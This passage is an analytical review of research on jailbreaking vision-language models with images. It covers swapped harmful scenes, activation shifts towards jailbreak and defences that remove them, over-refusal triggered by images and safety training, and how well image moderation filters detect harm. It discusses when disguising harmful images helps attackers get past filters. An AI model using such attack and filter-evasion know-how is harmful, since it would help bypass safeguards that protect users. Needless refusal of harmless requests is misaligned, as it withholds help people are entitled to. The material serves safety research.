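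Their appendix includes a control for one version of this worry. In the original swap, 84% of the requests received scenes from a different category of harm, such as violence in place of fraud. The control reassigned scenes only within the same category, and the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B still fell by 8.9 points, from 23.2% to 14.3%. A clash between categories can't explain that drop. But the control doesn't rule out the rival reading, because a scene from the same category is still harmful and still on the wrong subject.

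The photographs and noise help to divide the effect. If relevance matters, relevant scenes should do better than neutral fillings. If off-topic harm suppresses compliance, swapped scenes should do worse than neutral fillings. Combining the differences that Chen and colleagues report for the runs with three answers per request gives these approximate rates for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Filling | Success rate |
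|---|---|
| Scenes for this request | 23.2% |
| Scenes for another request in the same harm category | 14.3% |
| Unrelated photographs | 13.9% |
| Noise | 13.7% |
| Scenes for another request, any category | 11.3% |

Relevant scenes are about 9 points above the neutral fillings, and swapped scenes are less than 3 points below them. Swapped scenes from the same category are no lower than the neutral fillings. Relevance is therefore more likely than suppression to be the main explanation.

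This evidence isn't conclusive, because photographs and noise differ from generated scenes in more than their subject. The runs with one answer per request also split the effect differently, with relevant scenes 5 points above the photographs and swapped scenes 7 points below the photographs.

Other evidence does point to some suppression. Li, Zhang and colleagues attached harmful pictures to unrelated harmless requests, and refusals rose on all ten models. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 2.0% of those requests without an image and 25.4% with a harmful picture. Attaching any picture may account for part of that rise. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that a blank image raised the same model's refusals of harmless but risky-sounding requests from 50.3% to 77.6%.

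Chen and colleagues also searched Qwen's answers for signs of refusal. They found them in 68.7% of answers with noise, 63.6% with swapped scenes, 49.5% with relevant scenes and 43.8% with unrelated photographs. Noise shows nothing harmful yet had the highest rate, so the higher rates for scenes than for photographs are weak evidence that harmful pictures suppress compliance. In a further analysis, compliance fell by about 3 points for each standard step in how strongly a composite matched the harmful request its scenes came from. This suggests mild suppression, but the analysis was only correlational and used existing answers.

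The paper describes three controls that would help settle the matter, but Chen and colleagues ran none of them. The most useful would surround the request with harmless, unrelated generated scenes. If those scenes did about as badly as the swapped harmful ones, the loss of relevance would explain the drop. If they did at least as well as the relevant scenes, off-topic harm would explain it.

Another control would generate a scene from a harmless paraphrase of the request, such as a locksmith's workshop for a request about burglary. This is the missing cell C, and it would show whether a relevant picture has to contain any harm. The remaining control would keep the relevant scene but pair it with a harmless restatement of the request. This would test congruence, or how well the picture and text fit together as one message. Swapping scenes reduces congruence as well as relevance, so a model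 might refuse simply because the picture and text don't match.

MMJailBench partly fills the gap at cell C, since its work settings did at least as well on average as its dangerous scenes. Together with the swap, this makes relevance the better supported explanation of the HADES result. However, the evidence comes from different models, pictures and judges, so it doesn't compare harm and relevance directly.

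### Floors, judges and borders

Chen and colleagues had good reason to use composites that display the request, because plain pictures left almost nothing to measure. They also sent each harmful request as typed text, both alone and with a harmless unrelated photograph:

| Model | Text only | Text with a harmless photograph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
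| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% |

When a model's attack success rate is already 0%, a floor effect makes a picture that strengthens its refusals look the same as one that does nothing. GPT-4o also stayed at 0% in all four versions of another experiment, which varied the pictures around a displayed request. The model resisted this form of attack, but we can't conclude that the surrounding pictures are irrelevant in general, because a weaker model or a stronger attack might have revealed a difference.

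The judge is another source of uncertainty. The main one, based on GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and Chen and colleagues counted 0.5 or more as a success. They treat differences of roughly 10 points as within the range of disagreement between judges, though a second judge differed from the first by as much as 18 points. The disagreement also changed with the picture. In the experiment that varied the surroundings of a displayed request, it was roughly 2, 8, 18 and 10 points in the four conditions, so it doesn't cancel out when one condition is subtracted from another.

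A drop of 11.9 points is therefore not far outside the margin. With the second judge, which doesn't come from OpenAI, the drop on the swap was even larger, from 32.3% to 11.5%. The drop looks real for Qwen3-VL-8B, but its size could plausibly be anything from about 12 to 21 points. In a separate check on 250 answers from the experiment that varied the surroundings of a displayed request, a human annotator agreed with the main judge 80% of the time.

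The least expected result was that the version with more blank space succeeded more often. Chen and colleagues rendered the composite with unrelated photographs in two ways. One method left white padding around each photograph, and the other forced each photograph into a square. On Gemma-3-4B, the padded version succeeded 60% of the time and the squared version 41%. White pixels made up 84% of the padded image and 33% of the squared one. The two methods also resized the photographs differently, so padding may not be the whole cause. Each success rate is based on one answer per request.

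Even so, the 19-point gap from a change not meant as an experiment is larger than the effect of swapping the scenes. Comparisons between harmful and harmless pictures often use images from different sources, with different borders and proportions. If such details can matter this much, layout may explain part of some published effects of "harmful content".

Attacks on Gemma-3-4B succeeded 41% of the time with sharp, unrelated photographs. Heavily blurring the same photographs raised the rate to 55%, and scrambling them until they showed nothing recognisable raised it to 61%. Plain colour gave 58%. Clear, irrelevant pictures therefore worked worst against this model, and meaningless ones worked nearly as well as a relevant harmful scene.

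### Screening pictures by their detail

If neither harm nor relevance reliably marks an attack, a defender might look for a simpler sign, such as an unusual amount of visual detail. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing 3,756 individual tiles from the composite attack images with 2,817 ordinary tiles of the same size, which included photographs, fliers and a meme. For each tile, they measured the entropy of its pixel values and its file size after JPEG compression, which is larger when an image has more fine detail.

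They scored each measure by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attack tile above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect screen gives 1. File size scored 0.63. Entropy scored 0.42, so attack tiles tended to have lower entropy than ordinary ones, probably because some of them show text on a plain background, which has low entropy, while photographs have a wide mix of pixel values.

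A screen based on file size would have flagged 67% of the ordinary tiles if set to catch 80% of the attack tiles. No service could block two-thirds of harmless pictures. Combining the two measures raised the AUC slightly, to 0.68, but the combined screen flagged 76% of ordinary tiles at the same catch rate. The test covers only one family of attack and treats each tile separately, so it doesn't rule out detectors that compare different regions of an image. It does suggest that a useful filter would have to respond to what a picture shows, including any text, and not just to how much detail it contains.

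## Why a harmful picture can weaken refusal or trigger it

A harmful picture can help an attacker by making a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but it can also make the same model refuse more innocent ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that, compared with no picture, harmful pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals of harmful requests from 90.7% to 76.9% and raised its refusals of innocent ones from 3.5% to 18.6%. Both effects matter to whether an attacker needs to disguise an image, because looking harmless helps only if visible harm would have made the model refuse.

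### Two accounts of weakened refusal

One explanation is that the image stops the model from recognising that a request is harmful. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, whether or not the model uses it.

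In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues tested whether probes could tell safe requests from harmful ones using the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. Each request came in two versions, one with a picture and one with a written caption in its place. At the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate on the captioned versions but only about 65% accurate on those with pictures. A probe trained on the captioned versions labelled about 70% of the harmful requests with pictures as safe. The researchers conclude that an image makes the model represent requests as safer than they are. The models answered more often when an image moved their activations further towards the "safe" side.

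On the other account, the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. Wei, Li and colleagues argue for this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026). They object that the evidence for the first account comes from requests that move the harm from the text into the picture, so the new wording might explain why the answer changes. Fraud is also much harder to show in a picture than a bomb, so the model may fail to identify what the user wants. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harmful wording and only added a picture.

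The two accounts differ on how much disguising the picture would help. If a jailbreak depends on the model failing to detect the harm, an openly harmful picture could make the harm easier to detect, and disguising it could help. If the model detects the harm and answers anyway, there is less to gain from a disguise.

### Measuring the push towards a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues start from harmful requests with pictures and divide them into those the model refused and those it answered harmfully. At each layer, they take the activation vector h at the last token of the input and average it within each group. The jailbreak direction d points from the average of the refused cases, μ_ref, to the average of the jailbroken ones, μ_jail, and has length 1:

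d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

For any single request, the image changes the activation by

Δh = h(text and image) − h(text only)

and the part of that change that points towards a jailbreak is

s = Δh · d

Real activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the refused cases average (1, 2) and the jailbroken ones average (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). If a picture changes the activation by Δh = (5, 0), then s = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. A different picture with Δh = (4, −3) changes the activation by the same total amount, but its s is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so it doesn't bring the model any closer to a jailbreak.

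To compare layers, Wei and colleagues divide s by the length of Δh, which gives 0.6 for the first picture and 0 for the second. In their data, this ratio tends to be above 0.3 for jailbroken requests and below 0.1 for harmless ones.

Because d is calculated to separate jailbroken requests from refused ones, jailbroken requests are bound to score higher on the data used to estimate it. The similarity between directions from three different datasets, each with three kinds of picture, is more informative. Every pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

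### Evidence that the model recognises the harm

Wei and colleagues first compared 3,000 ordinary picture questions with 7,290 harmful requests on LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models. In the middle and deep layers, linear probes could sort the inputs almost perfectly into harmless, refused and jailbroken. The jailbroken inputs formed a separate group. If jailbreaks worked by making harmful requests look harmless, those inputs should have been grouped with the harmless ones.

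However, the harmless questions came from a dataset for training VLMs and the harmful ones from jailbreak benchmarks, so a probe could partly be detecting the source. The harmful wording was also still in the prompt, so the activations would very likely contain some trace of it. The separation between refused and jailbroken cases is better evidence, because both groups came from the same benchmarks.

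The second piece of evidence is that many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. A model that describes an activity as illegal while explaining how to do it has presumably not misclassified it as harmless. But Wei and colleagues counted warnings by searching for phrases, and their list includes "please note that" and "it is essential to" as well as "illegal" and "unethical". In the example they print, "it is essential to" introduces both a genuine warning and advice on avoiding detection. The count is therefore probably too high, although the genuine warnings still need explaining.

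Wei and colleagues also used s, the shift towards a jailbreak, to study why some pictures are more effective than others. In one test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they added random noise at four levels to generated pictures of harmful scenes, with the highest level leaving only noise. The clearer the scene, the larger the shift and the higher the success rate. They attribute this to harmful visual information, but noise hides the subject of a picture as well as the harm in it. A picture of a parked car, for example, would also lose its relevance to a request about car theft if noise hid the car. Adding the same noise to relevant but harmless pictures would have shown whether the harm mattered.

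In another test, they took the five generated pictures that HADES provides for each request and ranked them by CLIP similarity to it. Pictures closer to the request produced larger shifts and more harmful answers. Differences between requests can't explain this, because every rank contained the same requests. The result is good evidence that the choice of picture matters, and it favours relevance as the explanation. But a picture that closely matches a harmful request will often show more harm too, especially if the five came from successive rounds in which the HADES team made its pictures more harmful.

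### Removing the shift

If the shift causes jailbreaks, removing it should restore refusals. JRS-Rem, a defence built by Wei and colleagues, checks the shift at each layer just before the model writes its first word. If s divided by the length of Δh is above 0.2, JRS-Rem subtracts s × d from the activation. In the two-dimensional example, it would change the shift of (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along d, and leave the other picture's shift unchanged.

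On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with generated pictures of harmful scenes attached to HADES requests, this cut the success rate from 77.3% to 12.2%. Wei and colleagues also varied how much of the shift they removed, using pictures that combined a harmful scene with the harmful keyword in writing:

| Change to the activations | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half of the shift removed | 46.2% | 52.5% |
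| Four-fifths removed | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| All removed | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Same amount removed in a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The last row shows that not just any disturbance of this size brings refusals back. In the reverse experiment, pushing refused requests along d turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. So d has a causal effect on whether this model refuses, which neither a probe nor a correlation could have established.

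This doesn't settle which account is right. A push along d could weaken the model's recognition of the harm, or it could make the model answer despite recognising it. Tests of ShiftDC, the defence that Zou and colleagues based on the first account, don't settle the question either. ShiftDC removes the part of the shift that makes a request look safe. When Wei and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered the success rate on the same HADES scenes only from 77.3% to 67.2%, but on MM-SafetyBench it lowered the rate from 80.6% to 44.3%. Rival methods also often do worse when somebody else runs them.

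JRS-Rem was also less effective on LLaVA-1.5-7B when the text was harmless and only the picture conveyed the harm, reducing the success rate on HADES from 67.0% to 35.3%. Perhaps the model gave some of those answers because it failed to recognise the harm, in which case the two accounts would be correct for different requests. On the two other main models, though, the defence cut the rate for such requests to below 10%.

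The main models date from around 2023 and have at most 19 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also tried three newer ones, again with the harmful scene and keyword combined. These are the success rates on HADES:

| Model | No defence | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% | 2.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% | 2.8% |
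| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The defence helped on every model, but Qwen3-VL-8B refused nearly everything even without it. A method that explains 85% of answers on a 2023 model may have little to explain on a current model, and a handful of successful jailbreaks is not much data for estimating a direction.

In a test on 100 requests, attackers who knew exactly how the defence worked succeeded on 14%, and attackers who didn't succeeded on 12%. The defence hardly affected LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on three tests of ordinary ability, but those tests don't measure how often the model refuses innocent questions about alarming pictures. A defence that restores refusals would be most likely to cause problems on those questions. The defence also requires access to the model's activations, so an outside customer of a commercial model couldn't apply it.

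### A lower bar or a blurred distinction?

The two accounts predict different responses to harmless requests. If an image makes it harder for the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the model should refuse harmful requests less often and harmless ones more often. If the image only makes the model more willing to answer, the model should refuse both less often.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* separates these effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Write H for the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F for the share of harmless ones. With z as the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve,

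d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here d′ (unrelated to the direction d) measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. The threshold c measures how readily the model refuses overall, and a higher c means fewer refusals.

The LLaVA-1.5-7B version whose refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half with a blank image also refused fewer harmless ones, down from 20.9% to 4.8%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of request, barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.12, while c rose by 0.85, meaning it became less inclined to refuse either kind. Across the study's 22 model settings, d′ showed no clear change in 11, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

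This counts against a general loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, at least for blank images. It is still compatible with an image making every request look somewhat safer, which would also lower refusals of both kinds. The blank-image study makes no claim about whether the model's judgement of harm changes.

Visibly harmful pictures may work differently. Applying the same formula to Li, Zhang and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives a d′ of about 3.1 with no picture and 1.6 with a harmful one, because the model refused fewer harmful requests and more innocent ones. The picture seems to make the model worse at telling the two apart, which would explain how one kind of picture can both weaken refusals and trigger them. But when the model refuses an innocent request that comes with a violent picture, it may be reacting to the picture rather than misjudging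 the request. In about half of the cases where a harmful picture turned this model's refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the picture before complying, so it may have treated the task as one about the picture.

Nandi and colleagues examined where LLaVA-1.5-7B separates toxic from benign inputs. They plotted each layer's activations at the last token in two dimensions and looked for separate groups. With text alone, groups began to form at the third layer and were clearer by the seventh. With pictures alone, they did not separate clearly until about layer 23. When a harmful request came with either a toxic or a benign picture, the two combinations were distinguishable only at the first layer.

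A two-dimensional plot can easily hide a difference that exists in thousands of dimensions, and the same paper's success rates suggest that this one did. Without the paper's proposed modification, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered harmfully 39% of the time with toxic pictures and 21% with pictures of animals and flowers. If the model's internal states had been the same for both kinds of picture, its answers would have been too. The gap was much smaller for the other two models, at 11% against 9% and 26% against 25%.

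*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that much of the effect comes from the presence of an image. The study attached benign and jailbreak pictures to the same harmful requests and compared the activations at three layers in each of five models. Both kinds of picture moved the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations of model and layer. The similarity was 0.95 at the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the jailbreak pictures moved the activations further than the benign ones did. Wei and colleagues' finding that harmless inputs hardly move towards a jailbreak doesn't contradict this, because their harmless inputs had harmless text as well.

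Subtracting the average shift caused by benign pictures raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals from 15.9% to 61.9% on 63 held-out requests, while subtracting a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The gain depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues searched the first generation step for standard phrases. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average gain across the 15 combinations fell from 41 points to 8, because the judge already counted most of the original answers as refusals. The direction also has to come from the same family of models, since those for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost unrelated and neither worked on the other model.

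### When a harmful picture triggers a refusal

The clearest evidence that a visibly harmful image can make a model refuse comes from tests that paired such images with harmless requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues used both harmful scenes and images of written harmful requests. They ran the models on their own hardware, so the refusals came from the models rather than a separate moderation filter.

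| Refusals of innocent requests | No picture | Harmful scene | Harmful request in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1% | 41.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 17.5% | 10.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.0% | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Average of all ten models | 2.6% | 18.0% | 29.2% |

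These figures lack a blank or harmless picture as a control, and some models become stricter when given any picture. The blank-image study included six of the same model settings. On the three Qwen3-VL models, a blank image also raised refusals of harmless requests, so the presence of a picture may explain part of the rise. On the other three settings, InternVL3.5-8B and the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a blank image slightly lowered these refusals (from 31.5% to 27.8% on InternVL3.5-8B). Harmful pictures raised them on all three, by about 15 points on both Qwen3.5-9B versions. The studies used different requests, but the presence of a picture is unlikely to explain this rise when a blank one has the opposite effect. Something in the pictures apparently caused the extra refusals on these settings, and the harmful content is the obvious candidate.

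Earlier work also suggests that a picture can trigger refusal. The blank-image study cites MOSSBench, a benchmark from another team, as showing that VLMs refuse harmless questions when the picture contains certain stimuli. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tests over-refusal, the refusal of requests a model should answer, using pictures that display harmful or benign instructions. The typed request is always to describe the image, so only the instruction in the picture changes. Neither benchmark needs a harmful request from the user.

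Written harm triggered more refusals than harmful scenes on eight of the ten models. Li, Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason inside the models. They searched each model for individual neurons that cause refusals. To test a neuron, they set its activity to its usual level for safe requests and checked whether a refusal became less likely. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total. Suppressing them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points on requests like those used to find them. For harmful pictures, they found between zero and nine neurons per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect.

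About five directions in the activations captured the response to harmful text, but capturing the response to harmful pictures took at least 50. A model that can read a picture of a written request can probably use the same neurons as for typed text, while a photograph of a crime has to trigger a refusal through more scattered activity. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which refused more often with scenes than with writing, don't fit this explanation.

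In Qwen3-VL-8B, an image pushes the activations towards refusal. The blank-image study measured the average change that a blank picture makes to the model's activations and added it to 100 harmless requests that had no picture. Refusals rose from 44 to 65. Subtracting the change from requests that did have a picture lowered refusals from 81 to 64, and random changes of the same size had no clear effect. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found a push away from refusal. The direction doesn't seem to be fixed by adding an image, so it must depend on differences between the models, which may include their safety training.

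### What safety training on images teaches

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that safety training on text did not fully carry over to intent conveyed by images in the six recent models they tested. They compared the images with text versions of the same requests, so their results don't show whether a picture should look harmless. Developers can fill the gap by training on harmful pictures. The best-known early attempt is VLGuard, a dataset of about 2,000 unsafe examples with pictures and 1,000 benign ones.

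*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with safety training on text alone. The comparison used FigStep, which displays requests as text in images, and MSSBench, where the same harmless instruction is safe with one picture and dangerous with another. In MSSBench, the model should help when the situation is safe and warn the user when it is dangerous.

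| Model and training | FigStep success rate | Right response, safe situation | Right response, dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no extra training | 58.5% | 99.2% | 5.0% |
| Text safety training | 18.8% | 99.6% | 3.8% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 64.4% | 62.1% |
| VLGuard with reasoned answers | 0.2% | 91.2% | 23.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, no extra training | 38.8% | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Text safety training | 30.6% | 99.3% | 1.0% |
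| VLGuard | 0.0% | 63.3% | 60.3% |
| VLGuard with reasoned answers | 0.6% | 88.3% | 35.4% |

Text training removed much of the weakness on Qwen2-VL-7B but little of it on InternVL2.5-8B. VLGuard training removed all of it on both models. However, the models then failed more than a third of the time in safe situations, which casts doubt on whether they had learned to spot dangerous ones.

Ding and colleagues gave the VLGuard-trained models safe instructions with the proper picture, with a plain white image and with no image. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 32.6% of the time with the proper picture, 42.2% with the white image and 17.6% with no image. For InternVL2.5-8B, the rates were 42.5%, 48.7% and 38.0%. Both models refused most often with the white image, which showed nothing. This suggests that the training had made them more likely to refuse whenever an image was present, and that much of their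 apparent success in dangerous situations came from refusing indiscriminately.

Ding and colleagues blame the over-refusal on the training answers, most of which were short apologies. When they replaced these with answers that explained why the input was unsafe, the models became far more helpful in safe situations but again missed most of the dangerous ones, so they still could not reliably tell the two apart.

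Later methods are designed to avoid this blanket caution. Gatys and Palaskar trained the model on its own benign answers alongside the refusals, and used 600 harmless control requests to check for over-refusal. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) trains on threat-related pictures instead of examples labelled safe or unsafe. It tests for over-refusal with MM-Vet, a general test of visual ability that isn't designed to show whether alarming pictures cause needless refusals.

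Measured over-refusal rates can be too high. *Compositional Unalignment* uses VLGuard's detector, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", so some cautious but helpful answers count as refusals, and the paper treats its over-refusal rates as upper bounds.

### Does visual safety training decide the direction?

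These results suggest the hypothesis that a harmful picture weakens refusals in models with little safety training on pictures but triggers them in models with enough of it. If so, disguise matters more as models get more of this training, because attackers only have a reason to hide the harm from a model that refuses when it sees it.

Safety training on pictures may help explain why an image can trigger refusal. VLGuard's developers released two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and a blank image makes only the one with safety training on pictures stricter. An internal refusal signal based on how the model handles text predicted 81% of the change in the version without that training but none of it in the version with it, possibly because the added training created a separate route to refusal. Chen and colleagues mention visual safety training as a possible reason why a harmful scene on a different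 subject might suppress compliance, though they didn't test it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests of ten models allow a rough check of how reacting to visible harm relates to refusal. Four models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B) refused at least 88% of the time when shown a harmful scene with a neutral question about the activity. These models evidently react to visible harm, however they were trained. On openly harmful requests, replacing a blank image with a harmful picture raised their refusal rates by an average of 0.1 points. The other six models refused the harmful scenes 10% to 62% of the time, and the same replacement lowered their refusal rates by an average of 2.7 points.

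The pattern is in the expected direction but weak, and nearly all of the drop comes from three of the six models. The four more reactive models already refused at least 97% of harmful requests with a blank image, so a harmful picture could hardly raise the rate further. The data therefore suggest that visual caution removes the weakening effect, but they can't show that caution reverses it.

The standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-8B refused harmless requests at almost the same rate without a picture, but adding a blank image raised the standard version's refusals by 27 points and lowered the reasoning version's by 23. The two may still differ in how much visual safety training they received, but they also differ in many other ways, and the blank-image study doesn't explain the direction of the effect. Most of the evidence also concerns blank pictures. If a model has learned to refuse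 whenever it sees an image, it would react to a photograph of a garden as it does to one of a stabbing, so disguising a harmful picture would not help an attacker.

A proper test would train copies of one model on increasing amounts of harmful-picture data, with the same text safety training for each. Each copy would then receive harmful and innocent requests with a relevant harmful picture, a relevant harmless one, a blank image and no image. Many of the requests should be ones the original model refuses about half the time, so that refusals can rise or fall. If the hypothesis is right, harmful pictures will produce fewer refusals than equally relevant harmless ones in the least trained copies, and more in the most trained. If refusals rise equally with every kind of picture, the training has only made the model more likely to refuse when any image is present. If the gap between harmful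 and harmless pictures is the same at every level of training, the hypothesis is wrong. The two LLaVA-1.5-7B versions would be a convenient place to start, since both are public and the blank-image study has already tested them with blank pictures and everyday photographs, though not with harmful pictures.

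## Filters and people who inspect the image

Most of the experiments on harmful and harmless pictures tested a model on its own. In practice a filter or a person may also see the picture, which gives an attacker a reason to disguise it even if the model would accept an openly harmful one. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People or filters inspect images before the model answers, or while it does.
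2. These inspectors react to visible harm.
3. The model can react to something else, such as a hidden embedding or the typed request.
4. Therefore an attack succeeds more often if its image looks benign.

The conclusion also requires inspectors to stop enough harmful pictures to cancel any advantage those pictures have once they reach the model. The number required can be calculated, but whether anyone inspects the picture at all depends on the attacker.

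An adversarial image doesn't need to look benign when a user runs an open model privately, because nobody inspects it. Developers release filters as separate programs, and this user has no reason to run one.

Someone attacking a hosted service may need an image that looks benign, but the service inspects the typed request too, so the image is little help if a text filter catches the request. Hiding the harmful content in the image would allow milder wording, but the image would then have to work on a model whose internals are secret, and images optimised on one model rarely work on others.

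The argument is most convincing when a third party plants the image. The user sees the picture before the model does, so a person inspects it even if the service has no filter. The user's request is also innocent, so the picture has to supply all the harmful content. However, the transfer problem is just as serious here. The picture also has to look ordinary as well as harmless, because coloured speckle could make a user suspicious.

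### Which services disclose image screening

Microsoft says its Azure OpenAI service screens both the prompts to vision-enabled chat models and the models' answers by default. It grades content as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The default threshold for each is medium, and the service rejects a request over the threshold with an error that names the category. Separate checks, also on by default, look for jailbreak attempts in the prompt. Customers can change these settings.

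A filter's criteria for harm can differ from a viewer's. Microsoft grades a weapon on display as low and a weapon in use against a target as medium. Its default policy may therefore accept a photograph of a gun that looks harmful to a viewer, which is sensible for a service whose customers include museums and sports shops.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers similar screening for images that users submit or models generate. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, the screening covers hate, insults, sexual content and violence, and in some regions also misconduct and prompt attacks. Text filtering is on by default, but customers have to turn on image filtering.

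OpenAI gives developers a free moderation model that accepts images, and also lets them request moderation scores together with a generated answer. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model checks images only for self-harm, sexual content and violence. Its categories for hate, harassment and illicit advice apply only to text, so a picture that illustrates fraud would fall outside its image categories. The accuracy figures in the same document are for text only.

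These documents are for companies that build on the services and don't describe what consumer chatbots do with an uploaded picture. Neither Microsoft's nor Amazon's page gives a detection rate, so those figures have to come from tests of individual filters.

### How often filters catch visible harm

A filter's recall is the share of harmful images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless images it flags. Instead of the false-positive rate, many papers report precision, which is the share of flagged images that are harmful.

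The most useful independent test comes from *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), which ran three filters on 1,500 AI-generated images. Eight people had labelled the images, with at least four votes per image. The filters were OpenAI's moderation model, Amazon Rekognition and one the paper calls simply ShieldGemma. Each cell below gives the recall, then an approximate false-positive rate calculated from the paper's precision, recall and label counts.

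| Type of harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6% / 3% | 63.4% / 2% | 37.2% / 13% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% / under 1% | 70.7% / 5% | 20.1% / 25% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / under 1% | 64.9% / 20% | 58.5% / 38% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 22% | 6.8% / 0% | 56.0% / 36% |

A false positive here is any flagged image without that type of harm, even if it shows another. This probably explains OpenAI's odd result for hate speech. OpenAI's model has no hate category for images, so the researchers used its highest score in any category, and most of the flagged images were presumably violent or sexual.

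OpenAI's low recall on self-harm is partly due to the threshold. The model's AUC was 0.95, meaning that it scored a self-harm image higher than an image without self-harm 95% of the time, but it rarely scored a self-harm image above the 0.5 that the researchers required. A lower threshold would catch more self-harm images but also wrongly flag more of the others.

Services have good reason to be cautious about lowering thresholds. If 100 of every 100,000 uploaded pictures were violent, the filter would catch about 69 of them at OpenAI's measured rates for violence and wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless pictures. Ordinary uploads may cause fewer mistakes than the generated images used to measure those rates, but false alarms would probably still outnumber correct detections.

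The test may also understate how well the filters work on photographs, because all the images were synthetic and Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the filters were trained mainly on real ones. The researchers also counted mildly harmful images as harmful, and a filter might reasonably let some of those through.

Developers report much better results for their own filters. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's open image filter and tests it on about 500 generated images for each of three types of harm. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) test theirs on 824 examples held out from their own dataset of labelled images.

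| Filter and test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2, sexual content | 89.7% | about 8% |
| ShieldGemma 2, dangerous content | 91.9% | about 9% |
| ShieldGemma 2, violence | 90.4% | about 10% |
| LlavaGuard-7B, nine types of harm | 91.39% | about 10% |

(The false-positive rates follow from the other figures the developers report.)

In both cases the test images came from much the same source as the training images, which favours the developers' own filter. On the LlavaGuard test, recall was 45.24% for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.56% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier filter from Meta. Part of the gap between LlavaGuard and these filters comes from different definitions of harm. For example, LlavaGuard's categories include disasters and criminal planning, but OpenAI's image categories don't.

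Independent tests of ShieldGemma have produced both better and worse results than its developers reported. The filter that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested did no better than chance on sexual images. But *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a competing filter, gives ShieldGemma 2 an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76.68% on sexual images from the UnsafeBench benchmark, while Google reports 64.2%. The paper suggests that a different threshold, prompt or choice of images could explain the gap. Google had relabelled its UnsafeBench images to fit its own policy, which left far fewer violent and dangerous examples. A filter's recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images and definition of harm the test used.

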